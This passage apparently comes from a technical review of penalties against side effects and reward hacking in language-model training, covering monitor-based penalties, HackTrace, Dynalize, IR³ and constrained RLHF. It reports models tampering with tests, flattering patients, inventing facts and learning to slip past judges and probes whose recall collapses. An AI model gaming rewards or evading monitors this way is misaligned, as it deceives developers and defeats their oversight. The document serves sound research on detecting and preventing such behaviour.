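Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) reviewed the field a year later in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. They called the first results promising for some types of side effects but found that important problems remained. Language-model agents now edit files, send emails and spend money, all of which can have side effects, yet no published work from 2025 or 2026 seems to train such an agent with relative reachability, AUP or the future-tasks bonus. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, observe that researchers have mostly studied unwanted changes by language-model agents during evaluation. The formulas also seem hard to apply directly, because nobody can list the possible states of a mailbox and a file system, and learning how well an agent could pursue dozens of other goals in them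 would take a lot of computation.

The closest attempt, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), applies an AUP-style penalty when the agent chooses an action and does not change training. It replaces the auxiliary values with scores from several smaller language models. An action's penalty is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action. After each step, the software raises λ if the agent caused harm and lowers it otherwise, aiming for a violation rate the user sets.

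One test used a text adventure game from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that tracks ethical violations such as deception and theft. The main agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the scores. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 steps.

| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
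| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Always the safest action | 0% | 35.0 |

The loosest target cut violations by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward, but the strictest reduced reward by more than a quarter. Rewards varied considerably between runs, so small differences mean little. Overman and Bayati also gave up AUP's main attraction, that nobody has to specify what counts as harm, by assigning each of the five scoring models a particular kind of harm to detect, such as dishonesty or unfairness. The baseline was the action with the fewest violations, and adjusting λ required counting violations after every step.

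Kovalenko and Redchych change the training, using declared effects instead of an impact measure. Every tool in their simulated office is labelled as harmless, reading, writing or destructive, and the model learns to ask the user before any destructive call. Fine-tuning on good examples raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate from 53% to 99% on familiar kinds of task, and from 52% to 81% on unfamiliar ones. Additional training that made bad calls less likely brought no further improvement. Asking first carried over only partly to new tools, so the approach still depends on what people have labelled and demonstrated.

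Anyone who trains a language-model agent with an impact penalty will have to keep it from becoming passive, like the SafeLife agent that stopped moving. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns of a similar effect from penalties on tool calls, which developers use to make agents more efficient. If the penalty is strong early in training, the model may stop exploring its tools and learn to avoid them even where they would help. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues raised λ slowly so that the agent could learn the task before side effects were heavily penalised.

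## Penalising misbehaviour that a monitor detects

Penalties on side effects target harm that nobody has named in advance. Often, though, developers know what they want to prevent, such as tampering with tests, and can recognise it when they see it. They can then run a monitor on the policy's outputs during training and subtract its score from the reward:

score = proxy reward − λ × m(answer)

Here m(answer) is 1 if the monitor flags the answer and 0 if it doesn't, or a score between 0 and 1. The monitor is usually a judge (a language model that reads and rates each answer) or a probe (a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations).

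### When cheating stops paying

Recall, q, is the share of cheating answers that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. In the three-answer example, tampering earns 2 − λq on average and the correct program earns 1 − λf. The correct program scores higher when

λ(q − f) > 1

With a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, λ has to exceed 1/0.85 = 1.18. If recall falls to 50%, λ has to exceed 2.22. If the two rates are equal, no value of λ helps, because the penalty lowers both scores by the same amount.

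This assumes that the model can write the correct program. On a task it can't solve, the honest alternative is the unfinished program, and tampering stops paying only when λ(q − f) exceeds 2. More generally, if an honest attempt succeeds with probability p, the condition is

λ(q − f) > 2 − p

The same monitor at the same λ can therefore deter cheating on easy tasks and fail to deter it on hard ones.

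The monitor's recall can also fall during training, because the policy may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the misbehaviour. A penalty that seemed strong enough given the initial recall may then be too weak.

### Three tasks with known loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested such penalties on Qwen3‑4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters. They built three tasks with loopholes that they could measure:

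| Task | What the reward should encourage | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Passing all the tests (3 points) with code that compiles (0.5 points) | The model can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | Agreeing with a physician's reference answer (1 point) | A wrong answer earns 0.5 points if it agrees with the patient's suggestion |
| Biography | Detail, factual correctness and quality in equal parts | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

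No prompt or earlier training encouraged the model to cheat. The researchers trained it with GRPO, an algorithm that draws several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They ran each condition with ten random seeds and turned off the model's written reasoning. Every run also had a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). Without a monitor, all ten runs on the standard coding problems still ended in cheating. A run counted as cheating if cheating answers outnumbered correct ones, or if the share of correct answers fell below half its starting level.

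The coding probe was trained on general examples of deception, not on this task. The judge was Qwen3 235B, a much larger model, and its instructions described reward hacking in general without mentioning the loophole. On answers from the coding task, the probe had 51% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, while the judge had 67% recall and a 3.5% false-positive rate.

At first, the researchers subtracted 3 points from every flagged answer, as much as a correct solution earns. Most runs still ended with the model cheating. With the judge, the model became slightly better at solving problems than it was before training, but remained far worse than a model trained without the loophole. With the probe, it became slightly worse than it was before training.

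The rates measured before training go some way towards explaining this. Cheating and solving the problem both earn 3.5 points before any penalty. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3p − 3f on average, and cheating earns 3.5 − 3q, so honesty pays only if

p > 1 − (q − f)

By this calculation, the model has to solve 36% of problems to break even under the judge and 59% under the probe. It was solving about 35% when cheating took hold. Even at the judge's initial recall, its penalty was therefore close to break-even, and the probe's was far too weak. The calculation is rough because some problems are much harder than others and GRPO compares only answers to the same problem.

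### Why random errors do less harm

To separate accuracy from other qualities of a monitor, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy did as well as, or better than, real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. With the 90% monitor, cheating earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 points on average, less than the roughly 1.25 points for an honest attempt. By the same arithmetic, the 70% monitor is fairly weak, since it deters cheating only on problems that the model solves more than 60% of the time. It still did at least as well as a judge that was 86% accurate before training, which mainly shows that the judge's initial accuracy was a poor predictor of its value in training.

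If the monitor's errors are random, every way of cheating has the same expected penalty, so the policy can't reduce its penalty by switching from one to another. Systematic errors give some ways of cheating a lower expected penalty, and optimisation makes those more common.

Suppose tampering in the three-answer example comes in two kinds, and nine in ten cases are of the first kind. One monitor misses 10% of all tampering at random. Another catches the first kind every time and always misses the second. Both have a recall of 90% on the base policy's answers. We can calculate the best policy under a KL penalty when each monitor also flags 5% of honest answers and λ = 2:

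| β | Tampering, no monitor | Tampering, random misses | Tampering, systematic misses | Recall with systematic misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1% | 1% | 1% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 14% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 0.2% | 17% | 0.3% |

As β falls, tampering becomes rarer if the monitor's misses are random and more common if they are systematic. Raising λ doesn't help when misses are systematic, because the penalty never applies to the tampering that the monitor misses. Testing on the base policy's answers can't distinguish the two kinds of monitor, much as held-out accuracy did not expose the faulty rewards that Tien and colleagues studied.

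The comparison of different judges supports the same conclusion. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had nearly the same accuracy on the coding task (85% and 86%) and the same recall. A policy trained with GLM 5.1 as its judge solved 19.4% of test problems, while one trained with Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, though Wong and colleagues tested only four and call for more evidence. Letting the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

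A second judge is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. In three of the runs, Qwen3 235B's accuracy fell by 43% over training. Three other judges' accuracy on the same policies fell by 30% to 34%, although none of them had contributed to the reward. The judges' errors were evidently related, as were those of the reward-model ensembles that Dai and colleagues tested.

Training the probe on the task itself helped much more. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating answers from three unmonitored coding runs, and it reached 92% recall. When they repeated those three runs with the new probe, none cheated. The probe also suppressed cheating in seven runs with new seeds, although its scores became less reliable in the new runs. The method also requires developers to let several training runs go wrong first, which would be very expensive with a large model.

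### Penalise or discard

A developer can use a monitor's output in several ways. A thresholded penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward of every answer whose monitor score passes some limit. A proportional penalty grows with the score, so it lowers the reward of nearly every answer at least slightly. The developer can also discard flagged answers so that they don't affect training.

Discarding reduces the number of cheating answers that training reinforces, but it doesn't discourage cheating. In the three-answer example, a monitor with 90% recall removes nine out of ten tampering answers, and the tenth still earns 2 points. Once the policy nearly always writes the correct program, the group's average is close to 1. A correct program then scores close to the average, while undetected tampering scores about a point above it and becomes more likely. Under a thresholded penalty with λ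 = 2, tampering averages 0.2 points, so training makes it less likely.

When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged answers using perfect labels, four of ten runs still ended in cheating. The labels covered only answers that both replaced the tests and got the problem wrong. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so replacing the tests became more common. When they discarded answers that the probe flagged, the probe's scores stayed reliable, but some runs still ended in cheating through errors that the probe had made from the start. Discarding answers that judges flagged brought no benefit.

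Penalties have to be large enough to discourage cheating. The researchers tried weights of half, one and two times the 3 points for a correct solution. At the lowest weight, the model cheated despite occasional penalties. This fits the arithmetic above, since halving the weight raises the solve rate needed under the judge from 36% to 68%. Across the settings they tried, the more the monitor contributed to the reward in the first 20 steps, the less often runs ended in cheating (correlation −0.65).

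A larger contribution from the monitor also correlated with a greater loss of reliability in the probes, though this correlation was much weaker. With proportional penalties at the highest weight, 40% of runs collapsed. The average penalty had become nearly as large as the reward for a correct solution, so the policy gained little by solving problems and ended up giving only incorrect answers. Such collapses were rare overall, occurring in 12 of the study's 670 runs.

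In one run, the probe had a low threshold and initially flagged about 60% of answers, all of them honest. By the end of training it flagged almost nothing, and no cheating had appeared. But its recall on stored examples of cheating had fallen from 89% to 48%. A developer who watched only the policy's answers would have thought the run a success and not noticed that the monitor had become much less useful.

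### Easier problems, less cheating

If cheating increases reward mainly when honest attempts fail, easier problems should reduce it. Wong and colleagues compared three coding datasets of equal size, on which the model initially scored 20%, 38% and 49%. On the easiest dataset, 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in cheating, compared with all of them on the hardest, and cheating became established about 70 steps later on average. Runs with monitors showed the same trend.

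On a common test set, models trained on the easiest dataset scored about 4 percentage points higher than those trained on the hardest, so easier problems do not appear to have reduced the models' skill. Doubling the length of the unmonitored runs on the easiest dataset from 400 to 800 steps hardly changed the cheating rate, which suggests that easier problems don't merely delay cheating. Of all the changes tried on the coding task, using easier problems depends least on the quality of the monitor. But a developer who needs the model to learn very hard tasks can't rely on it indefinitely.

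### Medical chat and biographies

For the other two tasks, the researchers combined what they had learned. They lowered the monitor's threshold to raise recall, replaced some of the hardest problems with easier ones, and used a more capable judge. When the monitor was a probe, they also discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them.

In medical chat, the improved judge reduced the rate of sycophantic answers by 23.2 percentage points compared with unmonitored training. The rate then matched that of a model trained without the loophole, with no loss of performance. The improved probe reduced the rate by 22.4 points and performance by 1.2 points. The improvements raised the probe's recall from 18% to 75%, but also its false-positive rate from 10% to 48%, so using it would have thrown away about half of the honest answers in the researchers' test.

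Cheating is easier to deter in this task than in coding. Agreeing with a wrong diagnosis earns 0.5 points, half as much as a correct answer, so the model gains from cheating only on questions it answers correctly less than half the time. The monitor has to deter cheating only on those questions.

In the biography task, the original judge and probe made no difference, and only the improved judge had a large effect. It reduced the cheating rate by 86.2 points, while the improved probe managed about 9. The average scores, each on a scale from 0 to 1, show what happened to the writing:

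| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Loophole, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Loophole, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Loophole, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The judge stopped the model from padding biographies with invented facts, but the share of correct claims still ended well below the share the model reached when trained without the loophole.

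Wong and colleagues conclude that no intervention fully removed reward hacking without affecting performance. This conflicts with their medical-chat result, where the judge reduced sycophancy to the level of training without the loophole and caused no measured loss of performance, unless they mean that no method achieved this on all three tasks. The biography scores support that reading. The researchers also knew every loophole in advance and could label each case of cheating, which made good settings much easier to choose than in ordinary training. A larger model might also behave differently.

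### Counting failed attempts

The trouble with discarding answers in the coding task came partly from labels that left out some attempts to cheat. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its monitor on the distinction between attempted and successful cheating, and labels attempts whether or not they succeed. For example, if an agent deletes a failing test but another test still fails, the attempt earns no reward, and a label that counts only successful cheating would miss it.

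They collected 173,561 trajectories from Qwen3‑8B, which had up to three turns to solve a programming problem and, in one version, could edit the tests. They measured monitors by AUC, here the probability that a cheating trajectory gets a higher score than an honest one on the same problem, where 0.5 is chance. On problems with editable tests, monitors trained on successful cheating had an AUC of only 0.13 to 0.65 for attempts to cheat, so some tended to score attempts below honest work. Monitors trained on attempts mostly reached 0.95 or more. The best version of HackTrace, which combines the model's internal activations with simple features of the finished files, reached 0.997 and took about 8 milliseconds per trajectory.

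Jiang and colleagues used only the activations for training. The reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the monitor's score, which ranges from 0 to 1. They compared HackTrace with a self-report probe, which reads the model's activations after it is asked whether it answered truthfully. The table gives results on unseen problems during 120 steps of training, averaged over 16 seeds.

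| λ | Cheating among passes, HackTrace | Cheating among passes, self-report probe | Honest passes per attempt, HackTrace | Honest passes per attempt, self-report probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.6% | 81.6% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 0.5 | 81.3% | 52.5% | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| 1 | 29.8% | 38.8% | 23.1% | 20.7% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 4.4% | 27.4% | 28.5% |

The sharp change around λ = 1 matches the reward calculation. When the monitor is certain and correct, a successful cheat earns 1 − λ and an honest failure earns 0. Cheating therefore earns more than honest failure when λ is below 1, even with perfect detection. At λ = 1 the two earn the same, and only an honest pass earns more. Under HackTrace, cheating disappeared at λ = 1, but only after a few hundred steps. In another training setting, λ = 2 was enough to reduce cheating from 85% to 2.4%.

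A strong penalty did not make the agent give up, whereas large penalties did in some of Wong and colleagues' runs. Honest passes more than tripled, because the agent had been cheating on problems it could partly solve. An honest pass can still be incorrect, however. With either monitor at high λ, only 16–17% of attempts were honest and also passed a set of hidden tests, compared with 3–6% without a penalty.

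The same experiment included a monitor based only on which words appeared in the code. Using it as a penalty at λ = 10 worked at first, but by step 240 its AUC had fallen from 0.96 to 0.14 and cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions in training. A HackTrace monitor that did not affect the reward still flagged 96% of those cheats. It was a good check, unlike the judges left out of the reward in the study by Wong and colleagues, perhaps because it drew on a different kind of evidence.

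HackTrace held up much better than the first probe in that study. It was trained on the same kind of task and the same model, and its successful runs used penalties of 2 to 10 times the reward for passing, whereas Wong and colleagues stopped at twice the reward. Both differences favour HackTrace, so the results don't show that its design is better. Its instructions also told the agent to pass the tests "by any means necessary", which explains the very high initial rate of cheating. When the researchers removed this invitation to cheat from the version with read-only tests, the agent cheated in about 1% of trajectories. False positives matter far more at that rate, because a monitor with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 85% of its flags on honest answers.

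### Penalties written during training

HackTrace had to learn from thousands of labelled examples of a known kind of cheating. When the reward is a learned model of people's preferences, nobody knows beforehand which features the policy will exploit. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, therefore use a language model to look for them while training is under way. Their method, Dynalize, trains on

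reward-model score − λ × (number of active penalties that the answer triggers)

Every five steps, a large model reads 32 recent answers together with their rewards. If it finds an undesirable pattern that the reward model seems to favour, it writes a description, which becomes a new penalty. A smaller model then checks every answer against all active penalties. The software removes a penalty once no answer in the sample triggers it.

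Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on two tasks whose outputs no program can verify, and measured quality with separate benchmarks. The peak is the best checkpoint, and the final phase is an average over checkpoints between steps 150 and 200.

| Task and training | Benchmark at peak | Benchmark in the final phase | Reward-model score in the final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
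| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, quality rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022. Dynalize ended with better quality than the best checkpoint of ordinary training, so it did more than early stopping could, unlike the KL penalty that Gao and colleagues tested. The model that proposed the penalties also graded the counselling benchmark and may have favoured its own preferences, but another judge, Kimi K3, also gave Dynalize a higher score in the final phase, 4.05 to 3.59.

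Many of the penalised habits are harmless in a single answer. A counsellor may reasonably begin a reply with "Okay", but without penalties the share of replies that did so grew from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, nearly every story came to include the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A monitor can detect such patterns by looking at several answers together, but would probably miss them if it saw only one answer at a time.

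The researchers then tried to repair the reward model. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the better answer avoided the habits they had found, added these to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy on test data barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on the new model soon exploited it too, mostly through different habits. This suggests that updating penalties during training works better than a single round of repair, although several rounds might have worked better.

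Dynalize can't penalise a behaviour before it appears, and it may be slow to detect a rare one. The 32 answers come from 16 prompts, and the method requires evidence from at least two prompts. If 1% of answers tamper with tests, a sample contains enough evidence only about 4% of the time, compared with 84% if 10% of answers do. The method therefore suits habits that do harm by becoming common, but not actions that are dangerous even once. Its λ of 0.5 also wouldn't remove the incentive to tamper in the three-answer example, where a single penalty has to exceed one point.

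### Subtracting the part of the reward that went wrong

Developers can also look for the exploited features after training. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) infers what training reinforced in a model that has already learned to exploit its reward. Because the best policy under a KL penalty depends only on the base policy, the reward and β, comparing the trained model's answers with the base model's should reveal the reward, up to a constant, even without the original reward model.

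The method trains a new reward network to tell the two models' answers apart. It then uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features, to write the reward as a sum of contributions from each feature. Using a few hundred examples of known reward hacking, it looks for features that contribute far more to the reward on those examples than they usually do (by more than two standard deviations). This splits the reward into a clean part and a hacking part, and further training uses

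new reward = clean part − η × hacking part

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose half of the 2 points for tampering come from a feature that means "reports success", and correct programs also get 0.2 of their 1 point from it. Tampering then scores 1 − η and the correct program scores 0.8 − 0.2η, so η has to exceed 0.25. Removing the feature without penalising it (η = 0) would leave tampering ahead by 0.2.

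Beigi and colleagues tested the method mainly on Llama‑2‑7B. The table compares several repairs in one experiment, where a second reward model served as the true reward.

| Method | True reward | Proxy minus true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.52 | 1.86 |
| KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 |
| InfoRM | 3.95 | 1.08 |
| Hacking part removed | 4.21 | 0.62 |
| Hacking part penalised | 4.38 | 0.41 |

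Most of the gain came from removing the hacking part, and penalising it added a little more. A version that sets a limit on the hacking part and adjusts the penalty automatically reached 4.35. In a separate test of excessive caution, the penalty reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while the model refused harmful ones about as often as before.

These gains are larger than those from the KL penalty or InfoRM, but the method also used more information, because someone had already collected examples of the problem. If nobody has noticed a kind of reward hacking, the method has no examples from which to identify its features. The reconstructed reward isn't unique, since many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Beigi and colleagues argue that they need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, even if it differs from the original. The reconstructed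 reward's rank correlation with the original averaged 0.87, so some of the features they chose to penalise may be wrong.

### Whether to penalise written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal a plan to cheat more clearly than the finished code does. If the penalty uses a monitor that reads this reasoning, the monitor may have a higher recall, which by the earlier formula allows a lower λ and so reduces performance on honest answers less. The monitor could also catch cheating that leaves no clear trace in the answer.

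However, developers want to read the reasoning because it gives some evidence of how the model reached its answer. If the reasoning affects the reward, training favours whatever reasoning scores well, even if the behaviour stays the same. Wong and colleagues report that a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues found that penalising reward hacking in the reasoning can fail to stop the hacking and can make the reasoning less informative. If the reasoning stays out of the reward, a monitor can still read it, and people can use what the monitor finds to correct the task or the reward.

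OpenAI follows the second course. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it states that the graders that score its models during training do not see the models' reasoning.

This doesn't isolate the reasoning completely, because the same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning influences the answer. Baldo and colleagues saw the effect in creative writing, where the reward model scored only the finished story. During training, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. That habit is harmless, but it shows that optimisation can change reasoning that no grader reads. Wong and colleagues also cite newer work suggesting that penalties on outputs alone can make reasoning less informative. They trained their own model without written reasoning, so their experiments can't show how large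 this effect is.

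## How strong the penalty should be

Each of these methods requires the developer to choose the penalty's strength, written β for the KL penalty and λ for the others. If the penalty is too weak, the policy exploits the errors in its reward. If it is too strong, a KL penalty leaves the base policy almost unchanged, and a side-effect penalty can produce an agent that does nothing, like the one in SafeLife that stopped moving.

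### What each mistake costs

In the three-answer example, the highest true reward achievable with a KL penalty alone is 0.54, near β = 0.8. Raising β to 2 reduces the true reward to 0.46, while lowering it to 0.25 reduces the true reward to −0.74. Too strong a penalty can lower the true reward by at most 0.17 here, because the policy at worst stays at the base policy, which has a true reward of 0.37. Far too weak a penalty can lower it by 2.54, because a policy that always tampers has a true reward of −2.

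Caution can reduce performance much more on real tasks. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. When a fixed rule checked the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without a KL penalty and 44.2% with one. When a language model judged the answers instead, a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 37.5% accuracy to 55.5% with the penalty, but fell to 1.9% without it. The right strength therefore depends on how wrong the reward is, and a developer who knew that could correct the reward instead.

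### Choosing without the true reward

For the KL penalty, there is an exact condition for the best strength. The penalised optimum multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β). If 1/β increases slightly, the expected true reward changes at the rate

Cov(true reward, proxy reward)

where the covariance is over the current policy's own answers. While it is positive, weakening the penalty helps, and the true reward peaks where it reaches zero. In the three-answer example, the covariance is 0.20 on the base policy, 0.01 at β = 0.8 and −0.27 at β = 0.5. A proxy that goes along with the true reward on the base policy's answers can thus go against it a little later in training. To find the peak, a developer needs the true reward of answers from the trained policy, and has to put something else in its place.

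Fresh human ratings are the closest substitute. People rate a sample of answers from policies trained at several penalty strengths, and the developer keeps the policy with the best ratings. This is slow and expensive, and it fails if the raters share the proxy's error. Suppose the raters in the example see only that the tests pass, so they give tampering the same one point as a correct program. The average rating is then 0.99 at β = 0.25 and 0.71 at β = 0.8, so the developer would choose the weaker penalty, although the true reward at that strength is −0.74.

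Researchers often evaluate runs with a stronger reward model, as Gao and colleagues did, because it is cheaper than human ratings. But if it learned from data similar to that of the reward model used in training, it may overrate the same answers. Picking the best of many runs by its score also favours runs it overrates. If twenty runs are equally good, and the stronger model's errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of one point, the winning score will be about 1.9 points too high on average.

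Held-out tests can only measure failures that somebody thought to test for. OpenAI's evaluations of the sycophantic GPT‑4o update looked good partly because none of them measured sycophancy. Rare failures are also easy to miss. A test of 500 answers has a 61% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a thousand answers.

Developers can instead watch for signs that the policy has started producing unfamiliar answers, such as the share of outlying answers that Miao and colleagues track. Ackermann and colleagues found that the training gradient grew when a model began to exploit its judge. Such signs can prompt a developer to stop a run, but they don't measure how much useful learning a stronger penalty would have prevented.

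### Penalties that adjust themselves

A limit is often easier to choose than a coefficient. "At most 1% of answers may tamper with the tests" means something to a developer, whereas λ = 1.23 does not. Constrained optimisation starts from the limit and finds the coefficient during training. The task is to maximise

expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence, subject to expected cost ≤ d

where the cost is a score for the unwanted behaviour and d is the limit. The standard method turns the limit into a penalty:

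L(π, λ) = expected proxy reward − β × KL divergence − λ (expected cost − d)

The coefficient λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, works like any other penalty strength, except that training keeps changing it:

1. The policy produces a batch of answers, and the software scores each for reward and cost.
2. A policy update makes answers with a high value of reward − λ × cost more likely, while the KL penalty still applies.
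3. The software compares the average cost of the batch with d.
4. It replaces λ with max[0, λ + η (average cost − d)], where η is a step size.

The penalty therefore grows while the policy breaks the limit and shrinks while the policy stays within it.

In the three-answer example, let the cost be 1 for tampering and 0 otherwise, with d = 0.01, β = 0.25 and η = 2. Assume for simplicity that the policy reaches its optimum in every round. At λ = 0, it tampers 58% of the time, so the first update raises λ to 2 × (0.577 − 0.01) = 1.13. That reduces tampering to 1.4%. Tampering now exceeds d by so little that λ takes about fifty more rounds to reach 1.23, where tampering settles at 1%. The policy then writes the correct program 96% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.94.

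A larger step size isn't necessarily faster. With η = 10, the first update takes λ to 5.67. The cost can't fall below zero, so λ can then come down by at most 0.1 per round. The steps shrink as tampering rises back towards 1%, and λ takes about 50 rounds to return to 1.23.

The true reward of 0.94 is far better than the 0.54 from the best KL penalty alone, but the improvement comes from being able to recognise tampering. A fixed penalty of 1.23 would give the same policy. Adjusting the penalty avoids the search for that number, which changes with the rest of the set-up. The same 1% limit requires λ = 1.37 at β = 0.5 and 1.09 at β = 0.1.

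### Constraints in training from human feedback

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) put the limits on the proxy rewards themselves. They trained GPT‑2, an early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One proxy measured how closely the words matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text-quality measures in place of the true reward.

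When the researchers maximised either proxy alone, this average rose and then fell. They call the proxy's value at the peak its proxy point. The two proxies were correlated, so the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks. The researchers found this pair by fitting a surface to ten runs.

They then trained the model to stay as close as possible to the base policy while reaching both proxy points. The version with the best final evaluation score allowed negative multipliers, so training pushed a proxy back down once it had passed its target. It scored slightly higher than a version that only required the proxies to be high enough, and it was more stable than ordinary training when both ran for three times as long. Another version kept the usual reward and added the limits, but it did worse, probably because its updates were less stable.

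The targets had to be fairly accurate. With targets 10% too low, the score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With targets 10% too high, training put too little weight on staying close to the base policy and pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful. A search that adjusted the targets within a single run also did well, though the small range of reasonable targets made the search easier. All these methods need some access to the true evaluation, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge.

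With a single proxy, this approach can't do better than a well-chosen KL penalty, because the policy closest to the base policy at a given expected proxy reward is always optimal for some strength of KL penalty. In the three-answer example, a target of 0.77 gives the same policy as β = 0.8. Any advantage has to come from balancing several proxies or from easier tuning.

*Safe RLHF* uses a separate cost, as in the tampering example. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model on judgements of which answer is more helpful and a cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, and it uses a moving average of the cost to smooth out differences between batches. The combined training signal, which *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) writes out, is in effect

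(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ)

The division stops the updates from growing with λ. Helpfulness and harm count equally at λ = 1, but by λ = 9 helpfulness has a tenth of the total weight. *Safe RLHF* also splits the KL penalty evenly between reward and cost, so that the penalty's share of the total stays the same.

Several later methods change how training enforces the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also take images, updates the logarithm of λ instead of λ itself. That keeps λ positive, but a λ close to zero then reacts slowly to a new violation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps λ, and its language-model experiment used a model with only 70 million parameters. A cap helps stability but can be too low. If λ couldn't exceed 1 in the three-answer example, tampering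 would settle at 2.4% instead of 1%.

For large networks, the theory behind these alternating updates guarantees at most that the *average* of the policies and multipliers over training converges to a solution, but developers deploy the last policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses this gap with a different update rule.

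Other successors drop the reinforcement-learning loop or strengthen the guarantee. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), SafeDPO optimises the constrained objective with supervised learning, HC‑RLHF requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method balances reward against cost while the model generates its answer, without changing the model's weights.

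### What the limit leaves out

Someone still has to define the cost, so a constraint may only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. In *Safe RLHF*, the cost model learns from human comparisons, as the reward model does, and can come to rely on the wrong feature in the same way.

Suppose that tampering in the three-answer example comes in two kinds, as in the discussion of monitors, and that the cost counts only the kind that makes up nine in ten cases. At β = 0.25, training brings the measured rate down to 1%, but the policy tampers 13% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.59. Tightening the limit to zero still leaves 12%. Even so, the flawed constraint beats the best KL penalty alone. At β = 0.1, it loses that advantage because 97% of answers now involve tampering that the cost doesn't count, although the measured rate is still 1%. An incomplete constraint therefore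 helps only while something else, here the KL penalty, keeps the policy from moving too far towards what the cost leaves out.

If the cost model wrongly flags 5% of honest answers, no honest policy can satisfy a limit of 1%, so λ rises for as long as training lasts. Dividing by 1 + λ then shrinks the weight on the proxy reward towards zero, and the policy mostly learns to avoid false alarms. If λ grows steadily, a developer should examine the cost model before continuing.

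The objection is weakest for narrow costs. It is much easier to tell whether an answer edited the test files than whether it was a good answer, and a developer can often check for such edits with ordinary software. A broad cost such as "harmfulness" may be as hard to define as the reward.

A limit on the average cost also permits rare disasters. An average of 0.01 allows a cost of 1 in every hundredth answer, but also a cost of 1,000 in one answer out of 100,000. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead limit the probability that the total cost exceeds some level ℓ. If the cost has mean μ and standard deviation σ, with μ below ℓ, Cantelli's inequality gives

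P(cost ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ² / [σ² + (ℓ − μ)²]

whatever the shape of the distribution. In their three simulated environments, this was the only method that reliably kept within the limit during training. The price is a lot of caution. To guarantee a probability of at most 1%, the average cost has to stay almost ten standard deviations below ℓ. If the costs followed a normal distribution, 2.3 would be enough.

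### Stopping early

A developer can also limit optimisation by stopping it sooner. Gao and colleagues found that their KL penalty worked much like early stopping. Early stopping takes less compute because a single run produces policies at many distances from the base policy, but the developer still has to decide when to stop.

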